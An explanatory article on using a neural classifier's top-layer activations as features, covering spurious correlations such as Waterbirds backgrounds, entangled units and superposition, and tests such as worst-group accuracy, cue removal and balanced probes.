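# Using a neural network's top layer as features: spurious features, entangled dimensions, and what to do about them

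## What it means to use a network's top layer as features

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a product review, and computes a score for each possible class. Each layer of the network turns a list of numbers into a new list, whose entries are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers until the right class usually gets the highest score. Many people who train or download such a network use the activations of its last hidden layer instead of its scores, because these activations summarise the input in a form that is often useful for other tasks too. The last hidden layer is the top layer (some papers call it the penultimate layer), and its activations are top-layer features.

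*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) defines a representation as a function that maps a data point of m numbers to a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than m. Its examples of data points are 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and product reviews stored as 5,000 word counts. Taking the top layer of a trained classifier is one way to get such a function. Wang and Jordan reasonably call this a heuristic, because training improves the classifier's scores and any merit in the representation is a by-product.

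### The two parts of a classifier

The last step of nearly every neural classifier is linear:

$$\text{scores}(x) = W\,h(x) + b$$

The top layer, $h(x)$, is a vector of $d$ numbers that the network computes from the input $x$. The matrix $W$ has one row per class and one column per entry of $h(x)$, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the entries plus that class's constant, $\sum_j W_{kj}\,h_j(x) + b_k$. Together, $W$ and $b$ form the head. Using the top layer as features means keeping $h$ and discarding the head.

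A single entry of $h(x)$ is a unit, or dimension, and a weighted combination of units is a direction. Each row of $W$ is therefore a direction, and the old network used it to compute the score for one class. Cutting off the old head removes these rows but doesn't change $h$, so a new head can still use units to which the old head gave almost no weight.

Which activations serve as $h(x)$ depends on the network's design. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of responses. ResNet-50, a standard image network, averages each of its last grids into one number, which gives it a top layer of 2,048 units. Most such networks train on ImageNet, a large collection of photos labelled with 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has a $W$ with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Older convolutional networks put three fully connected layers after the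 filters. The third gives the class scores, so the second is the top layer.

A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and carries one vector per token through all its layers. A classifier needs one vector for the whole input, so researchers usually take either the final vector at a special classification token added to the input or the average of the final vectors over all tokens. BERT, a transformer often used to classify text, has one more small layer between the classification token's final vector and the head, so strictly speaking its top layer is the output of that small layer.

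### The procedure

1. **Train.** Fit the whole network, $h$ and head together, to a labelled dataset. Standard training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM).
2. **Cut.** Remove $W$ and $b$.
3. **Freeze.** Fix all the weights inside $h$. Run each example of the new dataset through the network once and store the resulting vector.
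4. **Fit.** Train a new linear classifier, with its own $W'$ and $b'$, on the stored vectors and the new labels. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are the common choices.

Only the last step is fitted to the new task. For a two-class problem on ResNet-50 features, logistic regression fits 2,049 parameters, while the full network has about 25 million. If training on the new task also changes the weights inside $h$, the procedure is called fine-tuning, and the features are no longer the ones the first network learned.

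### Where the practice came from

The idea of feeding a learned representation to a simple predictor predates the procedure's success on photographs. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) write that a good representation is, among other things, useful as input to a supervised predictor. They also give a reason to expect transfer. If a few underlying properties generate the data, and different tasks depend on overlapping subsets of them, then a representation that captures those properties for one task also captures some of what another task needs. The linear classifier on top depends on another assumption they state, that the properties in a good high-level representation are related to one another in simple, typically linear ways.

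Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested this on images. They trained a convolutional network on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, froze it, and fitted logistic regression or an SVM to the activations of its late layers. They wanted a method that works with few labels, because a network of that size will badly overfit if trained from scratch on a few dozen images per class. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, they used 30 training images per class and reached 86.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature. They point out that the comparison favours the network somewhat, because the earlier method had no access to ImageNet. The 86.9% came from the layer just below the top one, which did one or two points better on this task than the top layer itself.

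A year later, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, took OverFeat, a public network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, and applied the same recipe to tasks increasingly different from the original one. Using a linear SVM on 4,096 features, and adding cropped and rotated copies to the training images, they scored 69.0% on 67 kinds of indoor scene, compared with 64.0% for an elaborate system of part detectors. On 102 species of flower they scored 86.8%, compared with 80.7% for a method that also used outlines of the flowers. They concluded that such features should be the first candidate for most visual recognition tasks. However, their features came from the first fully connected layer rather than the last hidden layer, so this much-cited result supports late layers in general more than the top layer.

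The practice has lasted mainly because it takes little computation. Running the images through the network is the slow part, and it only has to be done once. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that after this step they could fit a new head on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor. Anyone with a few hundred labelled examples and a downloaded network can do the same on a much smaller scale.

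### Two hopes, and how each can fail

People who use top-layer features want them to work for other tasks. Often they also want to be able to look at a single unit, such as unit 417, and know what it measures. Wang and Jordan describe one way features can fail at each goal.

The first concerns transfer. Suppose a network learns to name the animal in a photograph, and most of the dogs in its training pictures stand on grass. Grass then predicts the label "dog" well, so the network may learn to represent grass where its user wanted it to represent dogs. On photographs of dogs indoors, that feature is useless or misleading. Grass is a spurious feature in this example, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A core feature, such as the dog's face, does determine the label. Kirichenko and colleagues collect cases from real datasets. Most ImageNet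 pictures labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. In another case, networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

The second failure is that a unit's value can be hard to interpret. One unit may respond both to the animal's fur and to the lighting behind it, so a high value could mean thick fur, strong light or some of each. Fur and lighting are factors of variation, underlying properties that differ from picture to picture, and a representation is entangled when one dimension carries several of them. Wang and Jordan note that the representation itself doesn't show how to separate them. In a disentangled representation, fur and lighting would lie along different dimensions. Bengio and colleagues had earlier hypothesized that representations differ in how much they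 "entangle and hide" the factors behind the data, and that much of a learning method's success depends on this.

To find out what a top layer contains, researchers often train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a chosen property from the frozen features. The computation is the same as in step four above, but the purpose is different. If a probe on the animal network predicts "grass" accurately, the top layer contains that information in a form that a linear map can extract. The network's own head may still make little use of it, because the head may give almost no weight to the direction that encodes grass.

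### Waterbirds

Most of the evidence on spurious features comes from a few datasets in which researchers know the spurious feature in advance. The most common is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took photographs from CUB, a bird dataset that marks the outline of each bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from a separate dataset, showing either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify the bird as a waterbird or landbird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

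A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four.

| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |

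Published papers disagree about which of these sizes belongs to which group. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, and the full breakdown in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) agrees. Kirichenko and colleagues list the groups starting with waterbirds on water and ending with landbirds on land, but give the training sizes in the order 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, which would make waterbirds the common class. A table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap. Both assignments satisfy the 95% rule, so it can't be used to choose between them. The breakdown by LaBonte and colleagues has a separate error in the test set, where it gives 2,225 for each landbird group. The test split of CUB has 5,794 images, which leaves 2,255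 for each, and that figure also fits the total of 6,993 validation and test images in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025).

A rule that uses only the background, labeling an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water, classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so the same rule is only 50% accurate there.

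Average accuracy can hide such a rule. When Sagawa and colleagues report an average on the test set, they weight the four groups by their share of the training set, so a model that misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land would lose only about half a percentage point. The measure that exposes the problem is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies on the separate groups:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

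For a ResNet-50 with standard training, they found an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

Some of that gap may come from faults in the dataset rather than from the backgrounds. *MaskTune* (2022) identifies two: some background scenes already contained birds, and some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names. The second fault appears in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021), whose list of seabirds follows Sagawa and colleagues and includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee. All three are landbirds whose names contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns probably picked them up. In the *MaskTune* experiments, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected data. The corrections can't explain the whole rise from 60.0%, because Kirichenko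 and colleagues got 74.9% with standard training on the uncorrected images. Differences of a few points between papers on Waterbirds therefore mean little unless the papers use the same version of the data and the same training recipe.

### Why the two failures are separate

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the label being predicted. A unit that responds only to water is very easy to interpret, but it is spurious for telling waterbirds from landbirds. If the task changes to naming the background, as in one experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, the same unit becomes a core feature and the bird becomes the spurious one, even if nothing inside the network changes.

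Entanglement is a relation between dimensions and factors, and it makes no reference to the label. Take a top layer with two units and two core properties of a bird, the shape of its bill $c_1$ and the webbing of its feet $c_2$. Suppose the units compute

$$h_1 = c_1 + c_2, \qquad h_2 = c_1 - c_2.$$

Neither unit depends on the background, so a classifier built on them should still work when the background changes. But the units can't be interpreted individually, because a high $h_1$ might come from the bill or the feet. A linear head can still recover $c_1$ exactly by taking half the sum of the two units, so its accuracy won't show that the units are mixed.

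Wang and Jordan treat spuriousness and entanglement as separate problems and give a causal criterion for each. The spuriousness criterion applies to representations learned from labels, and the entanglement criterion to those learned without labels. In a real top layer, both problems can occur in the same unit. If one unit encoded both bill shape and background, deleting it to remove the background would also remove the bill shape.

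## Why the top layer picks up spurious features and mixes them

In standard training, a spurious feature that predicts the training labels lowers the loss just as a core feature does, and the loss has no term that distinguishes the two. A small example with exact numbers shows that the result can be bad even when training finds the best possible classifier.

### When the best classifier uses the spurious cue

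Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the classifier see two cues that also take the values +1 and −1. The core cue $c$ equals the label in 90% of examples and the spurious cue $s$ equals it in 95%. Given the label, the cues are independent. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of a positive label:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)} = c\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + s\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$$

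This is a linear head with weights 2.20 and 2.94, and no other classifier has a lower expected log-loss. Whenever the cues disagree, the second term is larger, so the prediction always matches the spurious cue. Overall accuracy is 95%. It is 100% in the groups where the spurious cue agrees with the label and 0% in the groups where it doesn't, so worst-group accuracy is 0%.

If the spurious cue instead matched the label only half the time, its weight would be log(0.5/0.5) = 0, the core weight would stay at 2.20, and accuracy would be 90% in every group. On the original data, this second classifier's average accuracy would be five points lower than the first's, but its worst-group accuracy would be 90% instead of 0%.

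The core cue never changes the first classifier's predictions, only its confidence. The classifier assigns its answer a probability of 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they disagree. Encoding the core cue in the top layer therefore lowers the expected log-loss from 0.199 with the spurious cue alone to 0.119 with both cues, even though accuracy stays at 95%. Real networks can have a similar additive structure. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the scores for its background and its bird.

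### When the core feature would be enough

Unlike in the two-cue example, the bird in Waterbirds determines the label, so the best classifier doesn't need the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin to explain why standard training relies on the spurious feature anyway. The margin of an example is its label times its score, which is positive when the prediction is right. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, many weight vectors will do so. Gradient descent on the log-loss converges to the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Inputs with larger numerical values can produce the same margin with smaller weights.

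Their experiment has 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each. One input is the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another is a spurious feature that takes the values +10 and −10 and matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise. When the spurious input matches the label, a weight of 0.1 on it adds as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the core input. The classifier still has to fit the hundred or so examples where the spurious input is wrong, and it does this partly by memorising their noise. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On test data where the spurious input matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy was below 40%, and it stayed below chance even after 50,000 passes over the training data.

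Puli and colleagues also prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious input than on the core one if few enough examples contradict the spurious input, and if the spurious input's scale and the number of inputs are large enough. The result covers models with fewer parameters than training examples, so excess capacity can't be the whole explanation. However, they chose the scale factor of 10 to reflect the observation that networks usually learn spurious features first. Whether real networks behave like this depends on which features they learn quickly.

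### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to predict the label as well as that feature allows. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find models that use the simplest features.

In Shah and colleagues' best-known test, each image has a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset in one half and a photograph from CIFAR-10 in the other. Images in one class always combine a zero with a car, and images in the other combine a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random ones from either class, the networks' scores hardly changed. When they replaced the digits in the same way, the scores no longer had any relation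 to the label. One of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

A second test shows that networks can rely on a simple feature even when it predicts the label less accurately than complex ones. One input predicted the label with 95% accuracy using a single threshold. Each of the other informative inputs predicted it perfectly, but required a more complicated boundary because the classes alternated in seven bands. Fully connected networks used only the simple input and got about 95% on test data. With that input removed, they learned the banded inputs and got 100%. Unlike in the two-cue example, the best classifier here would use the complex inputs, so the training procedure is at fault.

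Gradient starvation is one proposed mechanism. For the log-loss, an example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a quickly learned feature has given an example a margin of 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to the learning of any other feature. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made it precise: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

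They also show this in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved clouds of points in the plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary could just separate the clouds, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary, but penalising large scores did. This supports the mechanism, because the penalty stops the margins from growing through one feature alone.

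### Later corrections

Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their findings extend beyond the datasets they designed. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than a ResNet.

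A network whose predictions don't use the core feature may still encode it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on stacked images like those above, varied how often the spurious digit matched the label, and then fitted a linear probe for the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the probe did almost as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. At 100%, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet the probe still did well if the core half showed digits or clothing. The networks clearly lost information about the core feature only when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much harder (cars against trucks).

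Gradient starvation may explain why the last few percent of correlation between the digit and the label matter so much. If the digit doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images, a network that relies on the digit has large negative margins on those images, so they keep contributing strong gradients. When the correlation is perfect, there are no such images to contribute these gradients.

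Their results on Waterbirds have the same pattern. They trained ResNet-50 models with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, then tested each on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background.

| Training images where the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
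| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The second column falls by more than 50 points, while the third hardly changes. These models started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied much of what they encode about birds, but the networks for the stacked images did not start from those weights. I therefore think simplicity bias strongly affects which features the head uses, but removes core features from the top layer only in extreme cases. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) studies one of these extreme cases, the digit-and-photograph task. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds designed to make each network learn something new, and probes recovered the photograph's class much better from the later networks.

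The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, a popular alternative that scales each weight's update separately. In a synthetic task with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one of correlation 0.9, Adam learned more of the core feature, while SGD relied heavily on the spurious one. But a preference for dominant features can also help. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which adds a spurious pixel to images of digits, SGD did better than Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright.

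The amount of data changes the outcome in both directions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A candidate classifier costs $L$ bits to describe and, on each of $N$ examples, $D$ extra bits for its imperfect predictions, so its total cost is $L + ND$. A complex core classifier beats a simple spurious one when

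$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

If the core classifier took 1,000 more bits to describe and saved 0.1 bits per label, the switch to it would come at 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with watermarks, and the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with those of real networks. But with still more data, the networks moved from the digit to the watermarks, which took longer to learn, predicted the training labels better and were just as unreliable elsewhere. The two-cue example resembles this second case because its spurious cue carries information that the core cue lacks, so more of the same data never drives the spurious cue's weight to zero. The calculation assumes that each candidate uses only one kind of feature, but the trained networks shifted gradually from one to another.

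### Rank degeneracy

Wang and Jordan trace spurious features to a gap in what any dataset can determine. Real images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels are so closely related that some of them are functions of the others. They call this rank degeneracy. Suppose pixel $x_j$ equals $g(\text{other pixels})$ in every image, and a function $p(x)$ describes the labels correctly. Then

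$$p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(x_j - g(\text{other pixels})\bigr)$$

describes them equally well for every value of $\alpha$, because the bracket is zero on every image in the data. Away from the surface these functions can differ as much as one likes, and even an infinite number of images from the same source would not decide between them.

The two cues give the smallest case. If $c = s = y$ in every training example, then the functions $c$, $s$ and $2c - s$ all fit perfectly. On a new example with $c = 1$ and $s = -1$, they return 1, −1 and 3. Wang and Jordan compare this to the familiar trouble with highly correlated inputs in linear regression, and regression also shows how training settles the matter. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights, which is $(c+s)/2$. If the spurious input is ten times larger, so that the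 model sees $10s$ instead of $s$, the same procedure ends at

$$\tfrac{100}{101}\,s + \tfrac{1}{101}\,c$$

and the prediction depends almost entirely on the spurious cue.

Rank degeneracy explains why a spurious solution can fit the training data perfectly, but a bias in training is needed to select it. The argument applies fully only when the data contain no examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird, so a classifier that uses only the background can't fit the training data perfectly. A network can still fit those few images by memorising other details, as the classifier of Puli and colleagues did with noise.

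### The loss does not fix the axes

None of this explains why a single unit should respond to several factors at once. One reason is that the head can undo any invertible mixing of the units. For every invertible matrix $A$,

$$W h = (W A^{-1})(A h)$$

Replacing the top layer $h$ with $Ah$ and the head $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the network's scores unchanged, so its loss and its accuracy in every group also stay the same. If each unit of $h$ represented one factor, most choices of $A$ would mix many factors into every unit, and the labels would provide no basis for preferring $h$ to $Ah$.

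Two common ingredients of training restrict $A$. The first is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the top layer is a linear function of the layer below, $h = Vu$. Replacing $h$ by $Ah$ changes the weights to $AV$ and $WA^{-1}$. A stretch usually changes the penalty, but a rotation or a change of sign leaves both sums of squares unchanged. The units $c+s$ and $c-s$ differ from $\sqrt{2}\,c$ and $\sqrt{2}\,s$ only by a 45-degree rotation and a change of sign, so weight decay penalizes the mixed pair and the pure pair equally.

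The second is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. Rotating the output of a ReLU generally produces negative values, which no ReLU can output. If the numbers entering the ReLU can take any values, the only matrices that turn one ReLU layer into another are those that reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors. Weight decay then determines those factors. This restriction applies to ResNet-50, which has a ReLU just before its final averaging, but not to the many transformers that have no ReLU between their last layer and the head.

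But a fixed set of axes can still be a mixed one. Take

$$h_1 = c + s + 2, \qquad h_2 = c - s + 2$$

When the cues take values of +1 and −1, neither unit is ever negative, so a ReLU passes both through unchanged. The ReLU prevents this solution from being rotated freely, but it does not favor learning separate units for $c$ and $s$. Identifying the true factors requires further assumptions, which identifiability theorems state.

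### More features than units

Mixing becomes unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues studied this case in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks to compress $n$ features into $m < n$ units and then reconstruct all $n$ using a ReLU at the output. The networks often represented more than $m$ features by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which the paper calls superposition.

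For example, two units can represent three features in superposition if the features have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which point to the corners of a triangle. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the two units onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two features are active together, each with strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are reconstructed at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rarely active together. It also makes the units hard to interpret, since the first unit here responds to all three features.

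Larger layers have room for more nearly orthogonal directions. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a great many directions can coexist with little interference. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks use almost-orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions.

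It is uncertain how much of this applies to a classifier's top layer. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. Those models have to reconstruct every feature, while a classifier needs only the features that predict its labels. Long training can also make the examples of a class nearly identical in the top layer (neural collapse). *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that, in the same toy model, the feature directions can be orthogonal as long as the represented features do not outnumber the units. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 units and two classes of bird may well meet that condition. Its units can still mix features, because the rotation argument applies even when there are enough units for every feature.

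### Averaging over the image

Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 also mix features when they average each filter's grid of responses into a single unit. Suppose a filter responds to a duck's bill near the centre of the picture and to ripples near the bottom. The two responses appear in different parts of the grid, but a total response of 98 over 49 cells averages to 2 whether it came from the bill or the ripples, so the unit's value doesn't show which one was there.

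*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) identifies this averaging as the main cause of entangled units in convolutional networks, and its measurements on stacked digit-and-photograph images support this. The paper also argues that when a unit carries both core and spurious information, a retrained head can only keep both or suppress both.

### What a linear head can do with mixed units

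That trade-off is real for a head that can only keep or drop whole units, but a linear head can also combine them. Take the units $h_1 = c + s$ and $h_2 = c - s$, both of them mixtures of the core and the spurious cue. A head with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ computes

$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,c + (w_1 - w_2)\,s$$

Equal weights cancel the spurious cue, just as half the sum of the two units gave back the bill shape in the earlier example. With the 90% and 95% cues from the start of this section, standard training would give $w_1 = 2.57$ and $w_2 = -0.37$, equivalent to weights of 2.20 on $c$ and 2.94 on $s$. After balancing the spurious cue, the best value for both $w_1$ and $w_2$ is 1.10. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, though both units are as mixed as before.

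This works because the two cues lie along different directions of the top layer. More generally, suppose $h = a\,c + b\,s$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors with one entry per unit. Unless $a$ is a multiple of $b$, some linear head can recover $c$ with no contribution from $s$. Average pooling is linear, so the head can still separate bill from ripples after pooling if different filters respond to them in different proportions.

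The proportions have to differ enough. With $h_1 = c + s$ and $h_2 = c + 0.9\,s$, the head needs weights of −9 and 10 to recover $c$. Those weights would make independent noise of equal size in the two units about 13 times larger, whereas the half-and-half weights above shrink it to 0.7 times its size. Fitting a head to a few hundred examples may not produce such extreme weights, and a penalty on large weights discourages them. Nonlinear mixing, such as a unit that computes the product of $c$ and $s$, can also prevent a linear head from recovering the core feature. Chew and Wang found that retraining the head only partly removed the influence of the spurious half of their images. Mixed units alone can't explain that result, because a linear head can cancel out a spurious feature that every unit carries if the core feature has a sufficiently different direction.

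## Testing whether the features are spurious

A top layer can encode a spurious feature that the head ignores, so researchers have to test both what the features contain and how the head uses them. Comparing accuracy across groups and altering the suspected cue in the input test the features and the head together, while a linear probe tests the features alone. For all these tests, researchers must already suspect a specific cue, such as the background. If they don't, they have to look for one in the images that most strongly activate the heavily weighted units.

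Anyone who has fitted a new head to downloaded features should test the new head's predictions, since it may rely on units that the old head ignored.

### Accuracy by group

Measuring accuracy by group requires a test set that records the spurious feature as well as the label for every image. The most informative comparison is between groups that share a label and differ only in the spurious feature. For example, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) trained a ResNet-50 to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs from the ISIC archive. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and no malignant image does. The paper added patches to 479 malignant test images to create the missing group.

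| Lesion | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 100% | 94.3% |
| Malignant | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The average accuracy was 90.1%, but accuracy in the worst group was 64.4%. The imbalance in the training set, which has 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones, is a likelier cause of this gap than the patches. A network that used patches to identify benign lesions should do worse on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without one, and this network did not. The added patches may also have looked too unlike the real ones to have the same effect. On Waterbirds, the same comparison does point to the spurious feature, because the network of Le and colleagues classified 96.5% of waterbirds correctly on water and 72.9% on land.

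Small groups make these figures noisy. If the true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 75%, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points with the 133 validation images and 1.7 points with the 642 test images. The lowest of several noisy figures also tends to be too low. If four groups of equal size had the same true accuracy, the lowest measured accuracy would on average be about one standard error below the true value.

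A good worst-group accuracy doesn't show that the cue has gone. When Le and colleagues refitted the head on balanced data, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose to 85.8%. However, some units that kept large weights responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images that had one. The accuracies support this, since accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch was now 98.6%, 12.8 points higher than without one, and the patch had made almost no difference before. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell to 77.7%, making them the new worst group. The paper's headline measure doesn't reflect this because it is still calculated on the group that was worst at the start.

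Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a gap between groups also doesn't show where in the image the cue is. The usual remedy is a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction, but they warn that averaging heatmaps over a dataset can hide a cue that occurs in only some of the images.

### Removing or swapping the cue

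A more direct test is to change only the suspected cue in the input. The two-cue classifier from the previous section has log-odds of $2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$. Swapping the spurious cue changes the log-odds by 5.88 and reverses every prediction, which shows how heavily the classifier relies on $s$. Removing the cue, by setting $s$ to 0, leaves $2.20\,c$ and gives 90% accuracy in every group. This shows that the classifier has a usable core cue, even though its worst-group accuracy was 0%.

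Kirichenko and colleagues ran a removal test on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds with grey. For a network trained on data where bird type and background were 95% correlated, this raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. They also trained a network only on birds with grey backgrounds, so it couldn't learn to associate birds with scenery. It got 95.5% on grey backgrounds but 75.2% on the original images, about the same as the network trained on the correlated data. The rise in the first test therefore doesn't prove that the correlation caused the low accuracy, because unfamiliar scenery can also lower accuracy when a network has never learned to ignore it.

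The network trained on balanced backgrounds is the better control. Its training images had the same kinds of scenery as the 95% network's, and only the correlation differed. It got 91.9% on the original images, so the correlation lowered the 95% network's accuracy by about 18 points.

Kirichenko and colleagues also had the network classify the background instead of the bird. When bird type and background were 95% correlated, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the original images and 93.1% on images with the birds removed. This is evidence against the idea that networks simply prefer backgrounds.

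Removing a cue also means choosing what to put in its place. If the cue is a handwritten zero or one, a network may treat a black rectangle as a one, because ones have fewer white pixels. In the two-cue example, this would be like setting $s$ to −1 instead of 0. The log-odds would be $2.20\,c - 2.94$, which is negative for both values of $c$, so the classifier would misclassify every positive example. A researcher would wrongly conclude that it did not use the core cue.

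Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, avoid black rectangles for a related reason: networks trained on ordinary photographs have never met them, so a drop in accuracy could come from the strangeness of the image. They add noise to the suspected region instead. If $m$ is a mask with values near 1 on the cue and near 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $z$ is random Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\sigma$ sets the strength. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the content stays recognisable. A standard ResNet-50 identified 95.4% of their pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cost at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, cost at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise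 on core ones.

### Probing on balanced data

A linear probe for the core feature needs data in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the core one. In the two-cue example, the cues agree in 86% of examples, so a probe for $c$ would score 86% on a top layer that contained only $s$. On balanced data it would score 50%, correctly indicating that $c$ is missing. A second probe, for the spurious feature, is also useful because a high score means that a future head could come to rely on that feature.

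The probe's accuracy must also be measured on images it was not fitted to, because a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one, when there are more units than images. The top layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and a balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has only 4 × 133 = 532 images.

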